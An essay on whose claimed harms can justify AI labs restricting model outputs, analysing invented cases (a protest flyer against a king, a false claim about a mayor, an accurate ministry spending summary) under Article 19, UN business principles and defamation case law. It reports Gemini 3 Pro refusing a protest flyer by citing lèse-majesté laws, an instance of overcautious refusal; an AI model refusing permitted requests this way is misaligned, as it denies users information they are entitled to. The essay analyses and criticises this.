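# Whose Harm Counts When AI Labs Restrict What Models Say

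## The question and the human rights standard for speech

AI labs, the companies that build large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, limit what their models will write. They train the models to decline some requests, filter the answers and publish policies that forbid some uses. The usual reason is that an answer could hurt someone, such as a child or a woman whose stalker wants her home address. But companies, officials and governments also complain that model outputs harm them, and some of them ask labs to act on it. Every limit also makes it harder for users to find something out or say something.

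International human rights law offers a standard for deciding which claims of harm can justify restricting what a model says. The standard developed from the similar question of when a state may restrict one person's speech for the sake of someone else, and social media companies have since tried to apply it to posts. Three invented requests show how much these claims of harm can differ.

- FLYER: a user in Australia asks a model for a protest flyer against a foreign king. The king's country has a lèse-majesté law, which punishes insults to a monarch or head of state.
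- MAYOR: a user asks about a named mayor, and the model answers that a court convicted the mayor of bribery. No such conviction exists.
- MINISTRY: a user asks how a ministry spent its budget, and the model accurately summarises published evidence that the ministry misspent funds. The ministry complains to the lab that it is losing public trust.

A claimant is the person or body that an output allegedly harms. In FLYER, the claimant is the king, or his government acting for him. In MAYOR, it is someone who holds public office but is also a private person whose reputation can be damaged. In MINISTRY, it is a public body, meaning a government, ministry, army, court, council or other institution that exercises state power. Other claimants include companies (a model might invent a product recall), religious and ethnic communities, the public at large, and sometimes users, when a chatbot's answers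 contribute to a plan for self-harm. The law treats these claimants differently, listing a person's reputation but not a ministry's popularity among the interests that can justify a restriction.

An output restriction is anything a lab does that stops or weakens a model's answer. The plainest form is a refusal. A filter can cut an answer off halfway or block a name wherever it appears. An evasive reply looks like an answer but contains little information. For example, a model asked about the ministry might write that public spending is a complicated subject on which views differ. A lab can also block an answer in one country and give it everywhere else. A user can recognize a refusal and look elsewhere, but has no way of telling when a summary of the ministry's accounts has been thinned out.

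### Article 19 and the three-part test

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is a 1966 UN treaty that most of the world's states have joined. The first paragraph of its Article 19 gives everyone the right to hold opinions without interference and allows no exceptions. The second gives everyone freedom of expression, including the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds ...". The third allows states to restrict expression, but not opinion, for a closed list of legitimate aims: respect for the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health and morals.

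The second paragraph's three verbs, "seek", "receive" and "impart", matter for AI because they extend the article's protection beyond speakers, for whom "impart" would have been enough. The user in FLYER seeks the text by typing the request, receives it when it appears, and imparts it when handing out copies in the street. The user in MINISTRY may never pass the summary on, but still seeks and receives it. A user's interests in seeking, receiving and imparting information and ideas are the user speech interests that an output restriction puts at stake.

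The fullest reading of the article is *General comment No. 34* (2011) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the body of independent experts that monitors how states carry out the Covenant. The comment derives a three-part test for any restriction on expression from the article's third paragraph. The restriction must rest on a law that is public and precise enough for people to adjust their conduct to it. It must serve a legitimate aim. It must also be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it, and the state has to demonstrate this for the particular case.

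The Committee's general comment interprets the Covenant and adds no obligations to it. A government can therefore dispute the Committee's reading without breaching the Covenant by doing so, but it would need to offer a better reading of the same words, and it would be arguing against the body that hears complaints under the treaty. Sandy Coliver, writing for the Open Society Justice Initiative, a human rights litigation group, reported in *Article 19* that the comment followed two years of consultation and debate. Coliver expected it to carry strong weight before courts and tribunals, above all in the Middle East and Asia, which have no regional human rights court to give its own reading. The Open Society Justice Initiative's *UN Human Rights Committee* (2011), a notice that accompanied the comment, calls it binding on more than 165 countries, but that is true only of the Covenant.

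The comment also predates today's chatbots by more than a decade and does not mention generative AI, but its wording is broad enough that it could apply to it. Protection covers all forms of expression and the means of spreading them, including electronic and internet-based means. States may restrict websites, search engines and other "information dissemination" systems only within the limits of Article 19, and they may not stop such a system from publishing material merely because it criticises the government.

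### States have duties, companies have responsibilities

The Covenant binds the states that joined it, not AI labs. The Committee applies the duty to every branch and level of government, including local councils. If an Australian minister ordered a lab to suppress the flyer, Australia would have to justify the order under Article 19. The lab would not breach any treaty by suppressing the flyer on its own initiative.

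The human rights standard can also reach labs indirectly, because states must protect people from private acts that impair freedom of expression. The Committee limits this duty to the extent that the right is "amenable to application between private persons or entities". That phrase doesn't settle how closely a state should police a chatbot's refusals, and domestic laws differ. *Speech without a Speaker* (Bassini, 2025) compares American and European constitutional law and describes both approaches. In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online service providers to consider the fundamental rights of everyone involved when they enforce their terms, though it remains open whether rules of this sort extend to AI providers. In the United States, the Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that platforms make expressive choices when they select and order posts, and that the First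 Amendment's free speech clause protects those choices against the state. A lab could try to defend a refusal on the same ground.

For companies, the main international text is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed that June. The principles expressly create no new obligations in international law. Under them, companies "should" avoid infringing on the human rights of others and "should" address the harm in which they are involved. These rights include, at a minimum, everything in the Covenant, including Article 19. The responsibility applies to companies of any size, in addition to national law, and is not reduced when a government fails in its own duties.

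The text counts omissions among a company's activities, so declining to write a flyer can affect human rights as much as writing one can. The word "others" covers both the user, who has a right to seek information, and the mayor, who has a right under Article 17 of the Covenant to protection from unlawful attacks on reputation. A lab's responsibility therefore extends to the rights its restrictions may limit as well as those they protect.

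Under Principle 19, what a company should do depends on its part in the harm. If it causes the harm, it should stop or prevent it. MAYOR is such a case, since the lab's own model produced the falsehood, and under Principle 22 the lab should also help remedy the damage. If a company contributes to a harm, it should end its contribution and use its leverage, meaning its ability to change the wrongdoer's conduct, to reduce any harm that remains. A lab that blocked flyers about the king at his government's request would arguably be contributing to a harm, because it would be helping a state silence a critic who lives abroad. The hardest case is a harm linked to the lab only through a business partner, such as a telecoms company that licenses the model and adds its own filter against criticism of the ministry. The lab should then consider how much leverage it has, how crucial the relationship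 is, how severe the abuse is, and whether ending the relationship would itself hurt people's rights. If it lacks leverage, it can try to build some, for instance by acting together with other companies.

Under Principle 23, companies should comply with all applicable laws and respect internationally recognised human rights wherever they operate. When the two conflict, they should honour the principles of those rights as far as circumstances allow, and be able to demonstrate their efforts. A conflict arises only if the local law applies. The user in FLYER is in Australia, so a lab would need some reason to think that the king's insult law governs a flyer for an Australian street. If the same request came from inside the kingdom, the conflict would be real, and the lab might have to withhold the flyer there. The principle would still count against withholding it anywhere else, and against hiding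 the reason from the user.

Users cannot enforce any of this. The Guiding Principles leave legal liability to national law, and where no national law applies, a lab that ignores them risks mainly its reputation. The Principles still provide a standard for judging a lab's conduct that the lab did not write.

### Whether Article 19 reaches text that no person wrote

The discussion so far assumes that freedom of expression covers a model's output, even though a language model has no human rights and, on most accounts, no opinions to express. Aswad (2026), in *A New Frontier for an International Right with No Frontiers*, bases the argument on the user's rights, so the model doesn't need to hold any. Article 19 gives individuals the right to seek and receive information of any kind. Outputs of generative AI are information, so a government that restricts them restricts the individual's right and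 has to satisfy the Covenant's conditions. If a person then shares an output as part of their own speech, the right to impart information protects that as well. Under the corporate standards just described, companies that offer general-purpose AI services should respect the same freedom.

The treaty text protects the right to "receive" information and attaches no condition about where the information comes from. The word "receive" may still be a weak point in the argument, since one could say that receiving presupposes a sender, and most of the Committee's examples of protected expression are human activities, such as political discourse, teaching, journalism and art. But the Committee takes a broad view of sources in a related context, where the right of access to information held by public bodies covers records whatever their source or form. Readings from an automatic air-quality monitor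 also have no author in any meaningful sense, and it would be odd if a state could suppress them without engaging the public's right to receive information.

Bassini reaches a similar conclusion through constitutional law. Copyright requires a human author, but in Bassini's view protected speech can exist without a human speaker. A possible "killer argument" against this is that if freedom of expression is a right to speak, someone must hold it, and the words in AI text belong to nobody. Bassini considers several replies. Courts already extend speech rights to corporations, which are not human. The law could also attribute the output to the programmers through a kind of legal fiction. Finally, the question could be about the listener's right to receive information, which Bassini thinks is the perspective needed to decide whether AI content qualifies as speech.

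Some legal texts create a stronger need than others to base protection on the listener's rights. The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge "the freedom of speech" and names no holder. The European Convention on Human Rights, the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Covenant give freedom of expression to "everyone", which raises the question of who that includes. Under Article 19 of the Covenant, it would be hard to defend a theory of speech that belongs to no one, while a theory based on the user's own right fits the text well. European courts have given little guidance so far. Bassini finds a few national rulings on search engines' autocomplete suggestions, including a German one from 2013 that treated the suggestions as the search engine's own content, but none that settles whether they are protected speech.

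Bassini also asks what free speech protection is for. Three of the traditional justifications are positive: speech serves self-fulfilment, democracy and the search for truth. The fourth is suspicion of governments that want to control what people read, and Bassini judges that this suspicion remains fully relevant whether the source is human or artificial. In MINISTRY, for example, the ministry would have the same motive for wanting the summary gone if a journalist had written it.

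International institutions have taken a similar position. Anzabi (2026), in *In Geneva, the World Can Anchor AI Governance in Free Expression*, reports that in October 2025 the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression and counterparts from three regional organisations jointly declared that this freedom must be part of AI systems from design and training through to deployment. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, UN member states committed not to restrict information in ways inconsistent with international law. Because these are declarations and political commitments, users cannot enforce them in court.

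### The case against, and the Garcia ruling

Salib (2024) argues the opposite for American law: the outputs of modern generative AI are best understood as nobody's protected speech. In Salib's view, neither existing law, nor free speech theory, nor the way the systems work supports full protection, and outputs belong in other First Amendment categories with weaker safeguards. Salib worries that if every output counted as protected speech, courts might strike down the rules that lawmakers need against catastrophic misuse. Salib would leave lawmakers "significant, but not limitless, discretion". Lawrence Lessig, whom Salib cites, partly agrees. He thinks ordinary doctrine, applied unthinkingly, would probably protect AI outputs, and he takes that as a reason to rethink the doctrine.

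A second argument is based on intention. In *Does AI have speech rights?* (2026), a column in the Columbia Journalism Review, Anika Collier Navaroli concludes that text with no communicative intent behind it is not speech. The column draws on a 2021 article by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who described a language model as a system that stitches together linguistic forms by probability, without reference to meaning.

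A federal court in Florida came close to this position in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. A mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son killed himself. He had allegedly become addicted to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the suit, arguing that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the mother replied that output is not speech unless it reflects a human intent to communicate. She relied on a 1983 ruling in which appeal court judges declined to treat Blackie, a talking cat, as a person with speech rights.

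On 21 May 2025 the court let most of the suit go ahead. It accepted that the company could invoke its users' rights, much as a beer seller may invoke the rights of customers a law bars it from serving. But it was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". The company's lawyers had compared chatbots with video games and social media, which are protected, but the court thought they had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. The court also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody*, in which she asked whether a human still makes an expressive choice when a platform's owners hand the decision to an AI tool.

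In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes on internet cases, attacked the ruling. Goldman argued that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only sensible question is whose speech they are. Goldman also thought the company had given up some of its best arguments by relying on the listeners' rights rather than its own right to publish. Even so, Goldman was uncomfortable celebrating a right to receive speech when the listener had allegedly been addicted to the content and had used it for self-harm. That discomfort reflects a limit of the user-based theory. The theory is strongest when users want information for their own purposes, as in FLYER and MINISTRY, and gives much less guidance when the output harms the person whose right is supposed to protect it.

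The ruling decided little. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by an American free speech group, calls the court's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to an immediate appeal when a judge declines to dismiss a suit. The parties then settled out of court, and by July 2026 no court had given definitive guidance, the Columbia Journalism Review reported. The question has come up again in a federal suit over a shooting at Florida State University, in which a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack that killed her husband. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that she told the court OpenAI cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct.

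Salib's safety argument against protection loses most of its force under Article 19. Under the First Amendment, whether something counts as protected speech matters a great deal, because full protection makes a restriction on content very hard to defend. Under the Covenant, coverage only means that a restriction has to pass the three-part test, and a rule against instructions for making a pathogen has obvious legitimate aims. Anzabi makes the same point about sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. The argument from intention keeps a little more of its force, because Article 19 places the right to receive information inside "freedom of expression", so a critic can still insist that somebody must have expressed something. But the question that stopped the Florida court, whether the words are "speech", does not arise in that form under a treaty that protects information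 and ideas of all kinds.

Even if accepted, the critic's objection would change little in two of the three invented cases. In MINISTRY, people wrote the published evidence, and suppressing the summary keeps their findings from a reader. In FLYER, the user chooses the message, adopts the text and hands it out, so on any theory it is the user's own expression by the time the copies are printed. Only MAYOR involves text that no person meant and no human source supports. Even there, the user was seeking information about someone in public office, and a lab that blocked every question about the mayor would cut off true answers along with the false one.

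## Whose interests can justify restricting speech

Article 19(3) lists the aims that can justify restricting speech, but it doesn't state what they have in common. John Stuart Mill gave the best-known general account of justified restrictions in *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that society may use force against a member only to prevent harm to others. Neither the person's own good nor other people's disapproval is a sufficient reason.

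Mill argued, for example, that the authorities should leave alone anyone who writes in a newspaper that corn dealers starve the poor, but may punish someone who says the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. Corn dealers might lose public esteem in both cases, but Mill thought punishment was justified only where the words were likely to set off an attack.

### Harm as a wrongful setback to interests

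Mill used the word "harm" fairly loosely. In *Harm to Others* (1984), a book on the limits of the criminal law, the philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it more strictly. For him, a harm that can justify a ban is a setback to someone's interests that also violates their rights. People have an interest in whatever they have a stake in, such as their health, savings or good name.

Under Feinberg's definition, an act harms someone only if it both sets back their interests and wrongs them. A baker who loses customers to a better bakery next door is worse off but has not been harmed, because the new bakery has not violated anyone's rights. A broken promise that happens to leave the other person better off is not a harm either, because it wrongs them without setting back their interests.

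In MAYOR, the mayor has an interest in a good name and a right to protection from false accusations of crime, so both conditions hold. The ministry in MINISTRY is more like the baker. Even if it has an interest in public trust, accurate reporting on how it spent public money doesn't violate its rights.

The king in FLYER might complain that the flyer offends him. In *Offense to Others* (1985), Feinberg treated offence separately from harm, as an unpleasant state of mind that is usually less serious. He thought the law could sometimes prevent offence, depending largely on how easily the offended person could have avoided the experience. The king can avoid a flyer in an Australian street without effort.

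Feinberg was writing about criminal bans. A lab that declines to write a flyer doesn't punish anyone, so it might reasonably act on weaker grounds than a parliament. His definition also depends on a view of what rights people have. A royalist who believes kings have a right to deference will conclude that the flyer wrongs the king. The definition is still useful for judging complaints, because it requires anyone who claims an output harms them to name both an interest and a right.

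### Whether institutions have interests of their own

The comparison with the baker assumed that a ministry can have interests. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a group is an agent if it has beliefs and goals and acts on those beliefs to pursue those goals. Many companies, courts and governments qualify, and their beliefs can differ from those of the people in them.

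Suppose a panel of three will fund a bridge only if it is both needed and affordable. The engineer thinks it is both. The accountant thinks it is needed but too expensive, and the planner thinks it is affordable but unnecessary. Two of the three think the bridge is needed and two think it is affordable, yet two oppose funding it. If the panel votes on each question separately and acts on the answers, it will fund a bridge that most of its members don't want, so the decision is attributable to the panel in a way that it isn't to most of them.

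We can therefore reasonably attribute decisions to a ministry and hold it responsible for them. But a ministry can't feel pain or humiliation, and having goals doesn't by itself give it a welfare that matters morally. List and Pettit hold that the rights we give to group agents should depend on what is good for individuals. On this view, a complaint from the ministry counts only if some people would be worse off, such as its staff or the citizens who use its services. Those citizens also pay for the ministry and vote on the government that runs it, so in MINISTRY they have a strong interest in reading the summary.

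Someone who believes that a nation or a church has value beyond that of its members will reject this premise, and could think that an insult to the nation is bad even if no citizen is worse off. Human rights law mainly protects people, and the theory of reputation offers some reasons why, but the law doesn't settle the philosophical dispute.

### Reputation as property, honour and dignity

Reputation is the most obvious interest for claimants to invoke against an unwelcome statement. Simons (2024), in *Defamatory in Whose Eyes?*, describes it as a person's standing with some relevant audience, and distinguishes defamation, which damages that standing, from insult and offence. Harm to standing here means that people think less of a person or body.

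In a 1986 article, *The Social Foundations of Defamation Law*, the American legal scholar Robert Post found three accounts of reputation in English and American case law, each giving a different reason to protect it. On the property account, people earn a good name by their own efforts, as a merchant builds up goodwill, and a false statement deprives them of something with a market value. On the honour account, esteem comes with a social position, such as king or lord, and the holder doesn't have to earn it. On the dignity account, everyone deserves a basic respect as a member of society, and defamation denies it to them. Justice Potter Stewart of the US Supreme Court expressed this last idea in a 1966 case, writing that protecting reputation reflects "the essential dignity and worth of every human being".

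People can invoke both dignity and property to protect their reputations. A false report of a bribery conviction, for example, humiliates a mayor and may also end the mayor's career. In *Theories of reputation*, a comparison of German, English, American and European case law, Oster (2020) argues that dignity can't explain why courts protect a trading company's good name, since a company has no dignity and doesn't share in that of its employees. Its reputation is a commercial asset, so it can invoke only property. English law is consistent with this. Under the Defamation Act 2013, a company that trades for profit can't win a defamation claim unless the statement has caused it serious financial loss or is likely to.

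The dignity, property and honour accounts are all harder to apply to a state. A state isn't a human being, so the dignity account doesn't apply, and most ministries have no customers to lose, so the property account doesn't either. The honour account fits a lèse-majesté law very well, because such a law gives the king special protection for his position. But Arbel (2024), in *A Social Status Theory of Defamation Law*, considers this idea of honour largely obsolete and sees no continuing social interest in protecting inherited rank. Oster adds that neither dignity nor property would justify protecting a "national honour", and cites a 2018 decision in which a German court refused to recognise a Polish judgment that protected it.

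Arbel objects to Post's dignity account because people can lose a good name but not their dignity, as philosophers usually understand it. Post's property account is also odd, because a reputation consists of other people's opinions, which nobody can own. Arbel proposes that defamation law protects social status that people have legitimately earned. This would change the reasoning in the three invented cases more than the results. The mayor, if honest, has earned a reputation for honesty, while a ministry that misspent its budget has not earned one for careful spending.

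A different criticism is more helpful to institutions. Ardia (2010), in *Reputation in a Networked World*, argues that reputation is a public good as well as a private interest. People use it to choose a doctor or business partner they can't observe directly, so a false statement about someone makes that information less reliable for everyone. Ardia writes about personal reputation, but the same reasoning could extend to a ministry, since citizens also need accurate information about public bodies. This reasoning supports correcting false statements, and Ardia would emphasise correction and context more than money damages. It doesn't support hiding true statements, and in MINISTRY it counts in favour of the summary.

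### Private people and communities

In paragraph 28 of General Comment 34, the UN Human Rights Committee says that the "others" whose rights or reputations can justify a restriction are other persons, "individually or as members of a community", such as a religious or ethnic group. These rights include all internationally recognised human rights. For example, a state may protect the right to vote by forbidding voter intimidation, but it may not use that aim to prevent political debate, including calls to boycott an election in which voting is optional.

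Article 19(3) allows states to restrict speech to protect the people in a community, such as believers who face threats, but not to protect their beliefs. The Committee accepted Canada's transfer of a teacher to a non-teaching job after he had published material hostile to a religious community, because the transfer protected children of that faith in the school district. But the Committee considers blasphemy laws incompatible with the Covenant, except where they cover incitement to hatred that the Covenant requires states to prohibit. States may not use such laws to punish criticism of religious leaders or doctrine.

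Paragraph 47 sets out the main conditions for restricting speech to protect reputation. Defamation laws should allow truth and public interest in the subject as defences, and they shouldn't apply to statements that nobody could verify, such as opinions. States should consider decriminalising defamation, and prison is never an appropriate penalty. States should also consider not punishing untrue statements about public figures if they were published "in error but without malice".

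The output in MAYOR is a false statement of fact, so the truth defence fails and the mayor has a legitimate claim. The provision on honest error complicates that claim because the mayor is a public figure. But the Committee only asks states to consider such a rule, and lawsuits over AI errors raise the question of whether a model's error can be honest or malicious. The provision also concerns liability for a past mistake, so it does not justify repeating the bribery allegation once the lab knows that no conviction exists.

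### Politicians and heads of state

European and American courts have gone further than the UN Committee in working out how much criticism a politician must accept. The European Court of Human Rights applies the European Convention, a separate treaty whose Article 10 also allows restrictions to protect "the reputation or rights of others". Its judgments don't bind the Committee, but the wording it interprets is very similar. American courts apply the First Amendment, which doesn't list permitted aims for restrictions.

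The leading European case is *Lingens v. Austria* (1986). In 1975 Peter Michael Lingens, a magazine publisher in Vienna, criticised the Austrian chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, for defending a party leader who had served in an SS brigade. He accused Kreisky of "the basest opportunism" and called his conduct immoral and undignified. Kreisky brought a private prosecution, and the Austrian courts fined Lingens because he had not proved that his accusations were true.

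The Strasbourg judges held unanimously that the conviction violated Article 10. One reason was that people can prove facts but not value judgments, so a duty to prove an opinion true is impossible to meet. The other was that politicians knowingly open themselves to scrutiny by journalists and the public, so they must tolerate more criticism than private individuals. Kreisky still had a right to a reputation, but the judges held that courts had to weigh it against the interest in open political discussion.

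The US Supreme Court case *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) arose from an advertisement that supporters of Martin Luther King placed in the newspaper in 1960 about the treatment of civil rights protesters in the South. The advertisement contained several factual errors, including the number of times the police had arrested King. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police in Montgomery, Alabama, sued for libel although the advertisement didn't name him. A jury awarded him $500,000.

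The Supreme Court overturned the award. It held that public officials can win damages for a false statement about their official conduct only if they prove "actual malice", meaning the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Some errors are inevitable in free debate, and if critics had to guarantee every fact, they would withhold true statements too. The court also refused to let Sullivan treat criticism of the police in general as an attack on himself, because this would have turned criticism of government into libel of the official in charge.

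This rule now has prominent critics. Arbel reports that Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch have each called for a retreat from current federal protections, and that scholars of opposing political views want reform. They object to how much the law protects false statements about individuals. Making it easier for officials to win suits over falsehoods would help the mayor but do little for a ministry that complains about an accurate summary.

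In paragraph 38, the Committee says that the Covenant places a particularly high value on uninhibited expression in public debate about politicians and public institutions, and that an insult to a public figure is not enough to justify a penalty. All public figures, including heads of state and government, are legitimately subject to criticism. The Committee is concerned about lèse-majesté laws, laws against disrespect for authority or for flags, and special laws on defaming the head of state. It also says that penalties shouldn't be more severe merely because of who the target is.

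Under paragraph 38, the king in FLYER can't claim extra protection for being a king, but if the flyer falsely accused him of a specific murder, he could complain on the same terms as anyone else. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a study by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, describes laws that penalise criticism of authority and government as incompatible with the Covenant. This is a little stronger than the Committee's phrase "expresses concern", though the Committee also says that punishing media solely for criticising the government can never be necessary. The question matters in practice because Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused the Board's request for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand and cited lèse-majesté laws.

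### Companies

*Steel and Morris v. United Kingdom* (2005), heard by the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, arose from a libel suit by McDonald's, one of the world's largest companies. Helen Steel and David Morris belonged to a small campaign group that had handed out a leaflet accusing McDonald's of, among other things, selling unhealthy food and exploiting its workers. The libel trial took 313 days in court, and the two defendants, who had little money and no legal aid, largely represented themselves. They lost on several points, and after an appeal Steel owed £36,000 in damages and Morris £40,000.

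The judges agreed that McDonald's could sue. A company's size didn't deprive it of the right to defend itself, and there was a legitimate interest in protecting its commercial success for the benefit of shareholders, employees and the wider economy. But they found that the United Kingdom had violated the two campaigners' rights to a fair trial and to free expression. A state that lets a powerful company sue its critics must give those critics a fair chance to defend themselves, and the damages were out of proportion to the campaigners' incomes.

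In *Uj v. Hungary* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights explained how a company's interest differs from a person's. The journalist Péter Uj had written a column about a famous Hungarian wine made by a state-owned company, complaining that hundreds of thousands of Hungarians drank this "shit" with pride. The company filed a criminal complaint, and the Hungarian courts convicted and reprimanded him. They held that he was free to dislike the wine but that the word was unduly insulting.

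The judges in Strasbourg found a violation. They accepted that the company had a right to defend itself against defamatory allegations, but held that its commercial reputation lacks the "moral dimension" of an individual's social standing, where damage can affect the person's dignity. Uj had also expressed an opinion, in a column that was really about state ownership and economic policy.

In *OOO Regnum v. Russia* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights drew the same distinction between companies and individuals in a case about factual reporting. Russian courts had held an online news outlet liable for reporting mercury poisoning from a soft drink. The European court found that this violated the outlet's freedom of expression, and stressed the considerable public interest in news about consumer protection.

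A company's interests can justify restricting what a model says, but less strongly than a person's can. If a model invents a product recall, the manufacturer may lose sales, which harms people who depend on those sales for their wages or savings. The company has a weak case for restricting harsh opinions of its products or accurate summaries of safety complaints, and claiming to feel insulted doesn't strengthen that case.

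### Governments and public bodies

*Castells v. Spain* (1992) was an early European case about insulting a government. In 1979, Miguel Castells, a senator who supported Basque independence, published an article saying that the murderers of Basque activists went unpunished and that the government was behind the murders. The Spanish courts gave him a suspended one-year prison sentence for insulting the government and refused to let him present evidence that his claims were true.

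The Strasbourg judges found a violation. They held that the limits of permissible criticism are wider for a government than for a private citizen or even a politician. A government's dominant position obliges it to show restraint in using criminal law, especially when it can reply to unjustified attacks in other ways. But the judges accepted that Spain had been trying to prevent disorder, and they left states free to respond, without excess, to defamatory accusations that were baseless or made in bad faith.

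A year later, the House of Lords, then the highest British court, went further in *Derbyshire County Council v. Times Newspapers* (1993). The council had sued for libel after *The Sunday Times* questioned how it was investing its staff's pension fund. The judges held that a local authority has no right to sue for defamation at all, because it is of great public importance that any governmental body be open to uninhibited criticism. Even a threat to sue could stop people from publishing true statements that are hard to prove in court. Individual councillors could still sue over attacks on their own reputations, and the council could defend its record in public.

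The European Court of Human Rights brought European law close to this position in *OOO Memo v. Russia* (2022). The Volgograd regional administration had withheld a subsidy of about €145,000 from the city of Volgograd. A news website published an interview with an expert who said the region had lobbied for a local bus factory to win a city contract and had withheld the money in revenge when another firm won. The administration sued over its "business reputation", and a Moscow court ordered a retraction because the website hadn't proved the allegations.

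The Strasbourg judges unanimously found that Russia had violated Article 10, and four of the seven held that the lawsuit had no legitimate aim. The majority reasoned that companies need a good name to attract customers, whereas executive bodies exist to serve the public and are funded by taxpayers. Close public scrutiny of these bodies helps to prevent corruption and abuse of power. They can also answer critics through their press offices, and letting them sue could deter the media from reporting on them. As a general rule, a body that exercises public power can't sue to protect "the reputation of others". Its members may still sue in their own names if the public can easily identify them as the people accused.

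The three other judges thought this broke with earlier cases in which the court had accepted protecting the reputations of police forces, prosecutors and city councils as a legitimate aim. They would have accepted the aim here too, but found the retraction order disproportionate. The disagreement matters most when a statement is false and its author acted in bad faith. A public body could still win such a case under the three judges' approach, but under the majority's general rule its claim fails at the start.

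A different panel of seven judges followed the majority two years later in a case that resembles MINISTRY. In the European Court of Human Rights' *Mária Somogyi v. Hungary* (2024), a resident of the town of Tata had shared a Facebook post about a building that the municipality had sold. The post claimed that the buyer, a businessman, had paid too little and then rented the building back to municipal bodies at a very high price. The municipality sued Somogyi for five million forints. The Hungarian courts found the allegation partly untrue and eventually ordered her to pay 10,000 forints (about €28) in compensation, plus several hundred euros in costs.

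The Hungarian judges had argued that the town was acting as a property owner rather than exercising public power, so it could have a reputation like any other owner. The European Court of Human Rights rejected this argument because the town was managing public property with public funds and wasn't competing for customers in the property market. Since the lawsuit had no legitimate aim, the Court didn't need to decide whether €28 was too much.

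Somogyi won even though the national courts had found part of the post false, so the ministry in MINISTRY, which objects to an accurate summary, has an even weaker claim. Paragraph 38 of General Comment 34 also counts against the ministry, since states "should not prohibit criticism of institutions, such as the army or the administration". If the model's summary did contain an error, the lab should correct it because the user asked for accurate information, and that reason applies whether the error made the ministry look worse or better.

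### Institutions that depend on public trust

Some institutions can't work unless people trust them. Voters accept a loss because they trust the count, people obey judgments partly because they think courts are fair, and parents who distrust a health agency may ignore its advice on vaccines. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users lowers trust in an institution, that institution may soon be unable to do its job. It might then seem arbitrary to protect the institution's work but not the trust it depends on. The Hungarian court that first ruled against Somogyi reasoned this way when it said the restriction was necessary to protect public trust in state institutions.

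The main reply distinguishes harm to an institution's standing from harm to its function, meaning its ability to do its work. Suppose a model tells users that polling stations close at eight when they close at six. Some people will arrive too late to vote, whatever they think of the electoral commission. A rule against false voting instructions protects those voters and leaves everyone free to say that the commission is incompetent.

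The Committee's examples of restrictions that may be permissible fit this distinction, because none depends on whether the speech makes an institution look bad. Besides the rule against intimidating voters, they include limits on opinion polls immediately before an election, to protect the integrity of the vote, and limits on speech-making in a particular public place.

Harm to an institution's standing deserves different treatment from harm to its function, because trust is useful only when the institution deserves it. Citizens are worse off if they go on trusting a wasteful ministry, and the ministry has less reason to stop the waste if nobody finds out about it. Public criticism is also supposed to work by lowering trust. Voters learn something, think less of the people in charge and perhaps replace them. If this loss of support counted as harm to function, every effective criticism of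 a government would count as harming its function.

The judiciary is the clearest exception. Article 10(2) of the European Convention allows restrictions for "maintaining the authority and impartiality of the judiciary", and a court's authority depends at least partly on its public standing. In *OOO Memo*, the European Court described this as an exception for one branch of public power, based on its special role in society. In *Morice v. France* (2015), it had explained that courts need public confidence to do their work and that judges often can't reply to criticism because their office requires discretion. Even so, it ruled in that case for a lawyer whom the French courts had convicted of defaming two investigating judges.

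The better reason for treating courts differently is that judges can't easily defend themselves in public, whereas a health agency can hold a press conference. Public confidence is a weaker reason, because a health agency could argue that it needs it as much as a court does. The Covenant has no equivalent of the European clause on courts. Under General Comment 34, a state that punishes contempt of court has to rely on public order and show that the court's power "to maintain orderly proceedings" warrants the punishment. A state could therefore punish someone who shouts down a witness, but not someone who writes an essay calling the judge biased, unless the essay disrupted the trial. This makes the UN standard closer to a pure function test than the European one.

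National security raises the opposite difficulty. It concerns a state's function, but governments can stretch it to cover the state's standing. A model that revealed where troops would be tomorrow could get them killed. A model that accurately summarised evidence that soldiers had killed civilians might also weaken the army, by discouraging people from enlisting and allies from helping. A government could describe both as harm to the country's defence. The Committee asks for "extreme care" with security laws and says governments should not use them to suppress information of legitimate public interest that doesn't harm national security. It also found that South Korea could not rely on national security to restrict a statement supporting a strike.

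That guidance doesn't fully settle the case of the civilian deaths, because the government will insist that the harm is real. It helps to ask how the output would cause that harm. The troop positions are useful to an enemy whatever anyone thinks of the army, but the summary weakens the army only if readers judge its conduct and withdraw their support, which they are entitled to do. Some outputs would cause harm in both ways, such as a report on an unlawful raid that also named the informants who helped plan it. A lab could then leave out the names and keep the account of the raid.

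The distinction is least clear for false statements that damage trust. If a model invents a story that a vaccine is contaminated, people who believe it may fall ill, and the aim of protecting public health covers them regardless of the agency's reputation. If the invented story is that the agency's director took bribes from the manufacturer, the director has a personal claim, like the mayor's. Some parents may also refuse the vaccine, but only because they think less of the agency. In a related case, *Frisk and Jensen v. Denmark* (2017), a public hospital complained about a television programme on its cancer treatment. The Strasbourg judges accepted protecting the hospital's reputation as a legitimate aim and upheld the journalists' convictions. The court cited the case in *OOO Memo* without overruling it, so European law still leaves some room to protect the reputation of a public body that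 provides a service such as health care.

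## Testing whether a restriction on a model is necessary and proportionate

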